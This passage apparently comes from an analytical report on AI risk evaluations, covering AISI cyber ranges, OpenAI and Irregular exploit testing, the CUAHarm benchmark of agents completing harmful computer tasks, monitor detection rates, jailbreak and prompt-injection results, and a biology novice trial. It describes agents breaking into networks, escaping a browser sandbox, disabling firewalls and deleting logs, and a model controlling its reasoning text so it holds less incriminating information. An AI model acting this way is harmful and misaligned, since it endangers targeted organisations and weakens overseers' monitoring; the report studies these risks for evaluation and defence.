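| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average, no complete run |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 steps on average, complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Complete in 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Complete in 3 of 10 |
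| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not completed |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Complete in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | Not completed in any attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Complete in all 11 uninterrupted runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Complete in all 12 runs |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences between models. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower for the first time, which makes a real improvement more likely. In April the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

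The first two ranges are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, and the testers have planted weaknesses along the route. Nobody is defending the systems, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

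Sceptics have questioned how much such results matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This argument concerns how models are used and how severe the harm is, and does not dispute their measured ability.

### The hardened network

AISI built Zero Energy to test whether models could break into a better-protected network. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on individual machines,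 and separate domains for office work, administration and research.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the testers planted no route to the goal. They told the agent only to gain administrative control of the research domain. It had to discover a route that the designers did not know about, whereas an agent in The Last Ones can succeed by finding what the designers left for it.

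GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months on the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. It observed both models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

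The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, which suggests that the new range is much harder. The newest model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Even allowing for the small number of runs, this points to a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. No security team, human or automated, responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of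 this as "a position of assumed compromise", although the agents still had no login credentials.

The configuration mistake matters most for the thresholds, because the agents did not have to break in from outside. The result is still relevant to real attacks, since many intruders begin with some access, for instance through an employee's lost password. But it covers only the second part of an attack that starts with no access. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

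The range differs from a real company in other ways. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It also has no careless users and none of the neglected old systems that often give intruders an opening. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

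The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' technical ability, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. It is less convincing for the danger to a company with good defenders, because a security team could stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded, and would have plenty of time to notice one that works for 15 hours.

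### Real software under expert supervision

OpenAI's most direct evidence on Astra comes from laboratory tests in which the model tried to break widely used products. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. In ordinary security work with AI, a person chooses where to look and stops the agent from pursuing dead ends. Astra received a goal, the product's source code, working copies of the software and standard research tools. It could also use the web and divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

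The first target was a browser. Within 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

The second was an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, the exploit combined multiple flaws, but according to the system card, Astra needed only one. The attacker must already have an account on the machine, so this exploit alone would not let in anyone from outside.

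These results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the products were real and their makers did not know about the flaws. OpenAI has withheld the products' names while the makers fix the flaws, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the targets were. It reports running "several" such evaluations and describes two successes, but gives no overall success rate. The experts also made one important contribution by noticing that the first browser was not the real release.

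### Irregular's results

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, evaluated Astra separately, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. In FrontierCyber, the largest set of tests, the model has to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would have let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system.

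However, Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest category. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's report that the model had broken a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

Differences between the two sets of tests could explain the results. OpenAI allowed Astra web access, a large team of subordinate agents and 41 hours of work on the browser. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, and the system card does not include how much time or computing power Irregular allowed. Failure on a set of challenges proves only that the model did not succeed within the limits of that test, whereas success on one product proves that it can do the task at least once.

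The evaluators may also have used different standards for a hardened target. Irregular recorded successful attacks on browsers but none on fully hardened targets, so it must not have counted those browsers as fully hardened. It might not have counted the product that OpenAI calls hardened either. If so, the findings are compatible, and Astra can break well-protected commercial software but has not been shown to break the best-protected systems. The system card does not define "fully hardened", so a direct contradiction remains possible. To settle this, both evaluators would need to test the same product with the same budget.

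Irregular also tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with many steps. Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six and averaged 27%. On Irregular's 22 shorter tasks, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evading detection. AISI's ranges did not require evasion, so Astra's success rates there may overstate how well it would do in a monitored network.

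### Which parts of the thresholds the results support

The tests support much of the frameworks' scenario of an autonomous attack, but they provide only indirect evidence that a model can enable a beginner to carry out a sophisticated attack.

| Part of the threshold | Most relevant evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and carry out an attack from a general goal | Zero Energy | Supported in simulation, from a starting point inside the network |
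| Succeed against hardened targets | Zero Energy, OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests | Supported for well-protected targets, unsettled for the best-protected |
| Find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits without human help | OpenAI's expert-supervised tests, Irregular's FrontierCyber | Supported for several real products |
| Do so in "many" critical systems and at every level of severity | The same tests | A matter of judgement |
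| Break in from outside and complete the whole attack | None of the ranges | Not shown |
| Evade or outpace active defenders | Irregular's evasion tasks | Weak evidence |
| Enable a low-skilled person to mount a sophisticated attack | No test with human participants | Inferred |

OpenAI's Critical level has two conditions. The browser and operating-system testing is relevant to the one about unknown flaws, and Zero Energy is relevant to the one about novel attacks. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, presents the models' behaviour in the range as support for OpenAI's assessment. That behaviour only partly supports the assessment, because the agents started inside the network and nobody tried to stop them.

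Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, the automatic takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, is also close to being met. The Zero Energy test would be clearer evidence of this if AISI had installed current security updates, switched on the missing Windows protection and started the agents outside the network. Meta's Cyber 2 threshold requires agents to reliably exploit unknown flaws before defenders can find and repair them. Astra's speed makes that plausible, but none of these tests included defenders trying to repair the flaws first.

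The claim that agents could help low-skilled attackers is an inference. If an agent needs only a one-sentence goal, the user's skill should matter less. But AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and the other tests deliberately minimised human help. A beginner would still have to obtain a model without effective safeguards, set up the agent, reach a target and recognise when the agent had only appeared to succeed. In OpenAI's browser test, it took experts to notice that the first exploit worked only on a weakened copy. A beginner might have learned this when the attack failed, and might then have asked the agent to try again.

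## Tests of whether safeguards hold, and models that have none

A beginner who wants an agent to carry out an attack needs one that will comply. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and run other programs alongside them to detect misuse. Tests of these safeguards measure something different from tests of ability, since a model's ability does not determine how many harmful requests it refuses.

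### Harmful tasks on a working computer

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models control of a Linux computer and asked them to do harmful things. The main part of their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 tasks in seven categories, including stealing login details, tampering with data, disrupting the system and removing evidence. Some of the simpler tasks are to switch off the firewall or change a revenue figure in a company document. The agents worked in a sandbox, which was isolated so that they could not damage anything outside it, and the testers reset it before each task.

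Many earlier benchmarks recorded only whether a model refused. CUAHarm also records whether the task worked. When the agent finishes or uses up its 15 steps, a program inspects the machine. If the task was to disable the firewall, the program checks in the operating system whether the firewall is active. An agent that only claims success scores nothing. AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, also tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, but Tian and colleagues class it among the benchmarks that use simulated tools in place of a working computer. It can show that a model is willing to start a harmful task, but not whether the model's commands would have the intended effect on a real machine.

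The testers asked each model directly to do the tasks, without jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Each model tried the tasks both through a terminal and through a screen, mouse and keyboard.

| Model | Completed, terminal | Refused, terminal | Completed, screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
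| Mistral Large 2 | 80.8% | 1.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 28.9% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 36.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% |

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is now a historical record. In the terminal, GPT-5 completed 22 tasks, refused 29 and failed at one. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 28, refused 23 and also failed at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47 and refused one. These three models nearly always succeeded when they tried, so the gap between GPT-5's 42% completion rate and Gemini's 90% is almost entirely due to how often they refused.

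Tian and colleagues conclude that newer models are more dangerous as agents, because Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the terminal, the differences were three and four tasks respectively, which could easily be due to chance because each model attempted each task only once. The table also shows newer models doing worse, with Claude 4 Sonnet completing three fewer tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 completing eight fewer than GPT-4o.

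The difference between terminal and screen is much larger. On average, the models completed 65% of the tasks through the terminal and 28% through the screen. Refusal rates were similar, averaging 23% in the terminal and 25% on the screen, so they do not explain the difference. The agents were clumsy on the screen, where they opened the wrong application, could not find the button to close it and never got back to the task. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent with more elaborate software for planning and memory, completed 42% of the tasks through the screen. When asked to disable the firewall, it opened a terminal window and typed the command there. Gemini 2.5 Pro already did almost as well through the screen as through the terminal, so developers could not expect clumsiness to limit misuse for long.

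### Willingness and ability

The agent had a 90% success rate on harmful tasks, but most of these tasks require little skill. Many are routine administration done for a bad purpose, such as switching off firewalls, adding users and deleting logs. The agent already had the machine's administrator password and did not have to break in, find an unknown flaw or hide from a security team. Most runs ended within eight to ten steps, whereas AISI's practice network The Last Ones requires 32 steps that depend on one another.

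Someone with the password who knows the commands could do much of this without AI, and the frameworks' cyber thresholds all describe something harder. A high score on CUAHarm therefore shows that a model's refusals are weak, but is very little evidence that the model could help cause a catastrophe. The benchmark helps in judging access, because it shows whether people who intend harm can get a deployed model to act for them.

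A control experiment by Tian and colleagues supports this interpretation. They rewrote the tasks to remove the malicious purpose, kept the structure and difficulty the same, and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its refusal rate fell from 30.8% to zero, and its completion rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. Most of its original failures were therefore refusals of tasks it could do. Lack of ability still explains some failures, since Claude failed nine of the 52 tasks even when it had no reason to refuse. The control covered only one model.

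The same control shows a weakness of refusal as a safeguard. The work was much the same in both versions, so Claude was reacting to the stated purpose, and a model cannot check what its user really intends. This is one reason developers have come to rely on account information as well as the request.

### From chatbot to agent

CUAHarm has a second set of 52 requests of the kind people make to chatbots, such as writing fake news. Tian and colleagues tested each model on them twice, once as a chatbot and once as an agent with a terminal. The average compliance rate was 13% for chatbots and 28% for agents. Eight of the nine models complied more often as agents, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 3.8% to 21.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 9.6% to 44.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 28.8% to 17.3%.

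They infer that safety training for conversation does not fully carry over to agents. This is plausible, but the two settings differed in more than the terminal. They also used different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The agent's prompt instructed it to try its best and not to report failure too readily, and restricted its replies to commands and short status codes. The chatbot had an ordinary assistant's prompt. Part of the increase may come from the pressure in the agent's instructions rather than from the terminal.

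The paper lists the companies' public chat sites as the chatbot interfaces. If the tests ran there, the companies' own filters may also have raised the chatbots' refusal rate. A cleaner experiment would keep the instructions identical, change only the tools and repeat each request several times.

The cause of the gap hardly matters for estimating misuse, because people who build their own agents also write the system prompts. But developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the terminal causes the gap, the remedy is safety training on tasks that involve tools. If the instructions cause it, the model has to learn to refuse harmful tasks even when it is encouraged to finish them.

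### How well another model can watch the agent

When a model does not refuse, a monitor may still detect the misuse. Tian and colleagues had four language models act as monitors and judge whether an agent was working on a malicious task. On average, they detected 77% of the harmful computer tasks, compared with about 94% of the ordinary harmful requests. A fake news article written on request is plainly harmful, but an agent's work consists of many small commands that each look innocent. For example, copying a folder of pictures could be a backup or the first stage of a theft.

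The 77% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the monitors could read the original instruction and the agent's written reasoning as well as its commands. With only the commands, they detected about 65%, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Tian and colleagues excluded tasks that an agent had refused immediately from the second. Access to the agent's reasoning did not always help. One monitor mistook a deliberate attempt to overload a machine for a legitimate stress test when it could read the reasoning, but recognised the attempt as harmful when it could not.

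Tian and colleagues call this measure accuracy, but it is only the share of malicious tasks that a monitor caught, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. They do not report how often the monitors raised false alarms, which a company would need to know before using one. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the monitor catches 77% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. About 93% of its alerts would then concern innocent users, so the company would need further checks before acting on an alert, for example by closing an account.

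A method that summarises individual interactions and then looks for a pattern across the summaries improved detection by up to 13%. It suits agents well because the harm often lies in the combination of steps.

Written reasoning may become less reliable for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the text is less likely to contain incriminating information. In a test by AISI, Astra followed an instruction about the content of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that also see the model's actions are more robust. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and conceal the attack, a monitor with access to everything still caught every successful attempt. But an attack on a decoy is conspicuous, and many of CUAHarm's tasks may be harder to catch because they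 resemble normal work.

### Refusals in the newest models

OpenAI's 2026 tests were harder because they used jailbreaks instead of plain requests. The jailbreaks were a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. The figures below are the share that each model refused.

| Model | Cyber | Biological, most severe | Violence, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
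| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 12.1% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 10.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.0% | 89.3% |

Astra is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting these particular cyber prompts. Its failure rate is 8.5%, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. This gap is large compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

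But the comparison is unfair to the older models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the attackers targeted GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Astra gets to "move last". OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. To guard against overstating Astra's, it drew half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had not used in training. That is good evidence that Astra has learned more than a list of known tricks, but it doesn't show how Astra would do against prompts developed to attack Astra itself.

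These results also can't be compared with CUAHarm's, because CUAHarm uses plain requests and the cyber jailbreak test uses prompts selected for having some chance of success. GPT-5 refused 56% of CUAHarm's tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber jailbreaks, but these similar rates don't show that the two models' safeguards are similarly strong.

OpenAI has separate tests for models that can act, and grades their actions as well as their final answers. Its *Safety Overview* reports that Astra handles harmful agentic requests, including requests to commit fraud or help plan a violent attack, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI has also trained its models to act and answer safely in simulated working environments modelled on real cyber-related traffic. This training addresses the weakness that Tian and colleagues thought they had found in 2025. But OpenAI compared its own models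 on its own cases, so an outside group would have to run CUAHarm or a similar test on Astra to show how much the problem has shrunk.

Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 5.5 are also a developer's tests of its own model. The ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attack attempts at the first prompt, but even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

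### Why a high average may not stop a persistent attacker

A refusal is only a small setback for an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 26. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate, five attempts would be enough for a 90% chance. By this measure, Astra's improvement means an attacker needs about five times as many attempts, but it does not stop one who keeps trying.

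Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A model that has refused a request may refuse every similar one, which would make further attempts of little use, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. The fixed prompts are far more effective than an average user's, so 8.5% is not an estimate of how often Astra helps with harmful cyber requests in everyday use.

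OpenAI directly tests how the model holds up against persistent attackers, which converse with it, study its answers and change their approach. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a given number of attempts. Astra does better than earlier models, and the attackers in this test were quite different from those used to train it. But according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's worst-case pass rate is far from 100%, and a determined user will eventually succeed. The commentary adds that such a user may still be caught by the monitoring outside the model, which is OpenAI's real line of defence.

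Repeated attempts also matter when the victim is the agent's own user. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that someone else's agent will obey them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on Astra in coding, tool-use and computer-use settings. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, Astra's figure would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt. A planted web page can reach thousands of agents, so even that rate could produce many victims.

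Persistence can also work against the attacker. An operation that needs 20 steps gives the safeguards 20 chances to detect it. If each step had a 10% chance of detection, only 12% of such operations would go unnoticed. This helps only if detection has lasting consequences. A blocked user who can carry on in a new conversation loses a few minutes with each failure, but if the company closes the account, the attacker has to start again.

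### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model alone. In the deployed product, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reviews the content and blocks anything in a prohibited category. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the numerical activity inside Astra while it writes and can pause the answer for a check.

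OpenAI also tested the model and these safeguards together. Neither jailbreaks from earlier testing nor systematic variations of them produced working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that obtained help with developing exploits, and then introduced countermeasures. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outside attackers cannot. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

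Together these results suggest that breaking the full set of protections takes a lot of effort, at least for attackers who have to find a method themselves. It takes much less once somebody publishes a method that others can reuse. OpenAI describes jailbreaks as "endemic" to AI models and keeps a team on call to respond to new ones.

OpenAI also treats accounts differently according to how they have behaved. If OpenAI considers an account higher risk, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, and the monitoring draws on more of the user's history. OpenAI may also send the account for review, restrict its access to cyber features, suspend it or ban it. Businesses that offer Astra to their own customers can attach an identifier to each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest.

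This addresses a weakness that tests of single requests cannot measure. OpenAI's threat model includes users who split an attack into permissible pieces and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. Linking the sessions of one account makes such attacks harder, but linking different accounts is much more difficult. OpenAI also admits that account-level enforcement is coarse and will sometimes catch people doing defensive work.

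### Verified access for defenders

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. For example, a security team may have to write an exploit for a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous. At Astra's launch, OpenAI gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Members must turn on stronger account security, because a criminal who took over a verified account would get its privileges.

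OpenAI measured how often its models completed several kinds of security work with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But the programme does not remove every limit. In a separate evaluation of a much wider range of cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with verified access.

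For writing exploits, the level of access matters far more than the choice of model. Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of this work, while its less capable predecessor with Daybreak Blue completed 90%. The safeguards therefore also deny defenders without verified access nearly all of the model's help with demonstration exploits, and small organisations may find it hardest to complete the application for that access.

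Checking identities makes misuse less likely but cannot guarantee that users have good intentions. An employee of a verified company may be dishonest, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. OpenAI has also said it will restrict access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Classifiers, account bans and verified access work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model runs wherever its users choose, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that its developer cannot monitor what people do with it. Users can switch off external filters, retrain the model to remove its refusals, and pass the altered version on to others.

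Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. In CUAHarm's terminal tests, Mistral Large 2 refused one of the 52 harmful tasks and Llama 3.3 70B refused five. Newer open-weight models may refuse more, but their refusals don't stop people who remove them or find a copy with them already removed.

Supporters of open release argue that wide access helps defence because more people can study the models' safety and look for flaws. Zhang doubts that this benefit will outweigh the danger in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them and may not trust an unreliable AI tool with an important system. Zhang also cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage in the short term. The survey is weak evidence about the longer term, when defenders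 may have repaired many of the flaws that AI can find.

The main remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that they trail by six months to a year in general ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimates come from different times and tests, so they do not prove that the gap is narrower in cybersecurity, but they give no sign that it is wider.

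AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, the leading model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind can, and about 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind. These differences are substantial, but much smaller than the difference that access made to exploit writing in OpenAI's tests.

The lag also limits how much time a company gains by restricting a closed model. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should first be able to do this between August and November 2026. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would follow between early January and early April 2027.

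Defenders do not get all of that period. Suppose it takes two months to extend verified access to most of the organisations that need it, one month to find and fix an important flaw, and two months for users to install the fix. That is five months in total, so defenders finish two months early if attackers get an open-weight model of the same ability after seven months, and a month late if attackers get one after four. These invented durations illustrate how a programme that admits defenders slowly can waste much of the head start that restricted access gives them. Owners who update their equipment only once a year would gain little in either case.

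The forecast for Astra is uncertain because AISI's estimate covers only two models and the tasks it tested them on. Open-weight developers may need longer to match Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected products than to match an average score. They may also decide not to publish a model that matches it. But the lag would vanish if somebody stole a closed model's weights, so OpenAI now encrypts its copies of Astra and limits who can access them.

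Restrictions on a closed model protect less once an equally capable open-weight model is available. They still help, because many attackers lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves and prefer a service that works immediately. Those attackers have to use accounts that the developer can monitor and close.

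## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons and on fraud

An agent can carry out an entire cyberattack in software, so a test on a simulated network can come fairly close to a real attack. A biological or chemical weapon has to exist as a physical substance, and a fraud succeeds only if a victim pays. The frameworks list these threats together, but progress in hacking is weak evidence of progress in the others, so they may become current at different times.

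### What an agent adds in a laboratory

An agent that controls a computer can search the scientific literature, run specialised software, analyse data and keep track of a project with many parts. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that the danger is that agents make the work easier for people who already intend harm. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, nobody had carried out a biological attack with AI's help as of February 2026. Because biological attacks are so rare, this is weak evidence of safety.

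An agent cannot supply a laboratory, restricted materials or hands-on skill. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of success. If an agent raised the chance for two of those steps to 90%, the project's chance of success would roughly triple, but only to 2.5%. This calculation assumes only one try at each step, so it understates the chances of a group that can retry failed steps.

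Robots could eventually do some of the manual work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. An attacker would need access to a similar laboratory, whose operators could inspect or refuse the work.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could turn such knowledge into laboratory work, in a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience.

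For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers commonly use to deliver genes, not a dangerous pathogen. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other group of 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

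The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. In the cell task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but the AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

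*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the main result gives some confidence that AI had no large effect. That is fair in absolute terms, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed, but the trial rules out much less in relative terms. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, a ratio of about 2.2, which is within the interval.

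The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for a rate of 18.8% in the internet group, but the actual rate was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success from there would mean a rate of about 12% with AI, and a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting that. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is weak evidence of a modest benefit. It should count for less than the planned comparison, because analysts who choose a method after seeing the results have more freedom to find an effect. The trial therefore neither demonstrates uplift nor rules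 it out.

The trial's organisers also provided the laboratory and supplies, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. A real novice would have to manage all of this, and would normally face the safeguards that the trial removed.

### Why newer models may give a different result

Beginners may have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But in the DNA task, the models also often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, two research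 organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations and similarly concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

This matters for predicting what newer systems will do. A more accurate model removes the errors, and an agent that runs the sequence software itself can check its own answer and catch mistakes a novice might miss. Neither would help much with a novice's lack of hands-on practice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer biology tools make fewer sequence errors. But using AI more may not be enough by itself. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed in the cell task.

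The effect is already much larger on purely digital tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On SecureBio's virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone may come from the use of newer models. The rest suggests that novices miss much of a model's capability because they ask poor questions or ignore good answers. An agent doing the work itself would avoid that loss, but only for the digital part of the project.

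### Trials that stop at a written plan

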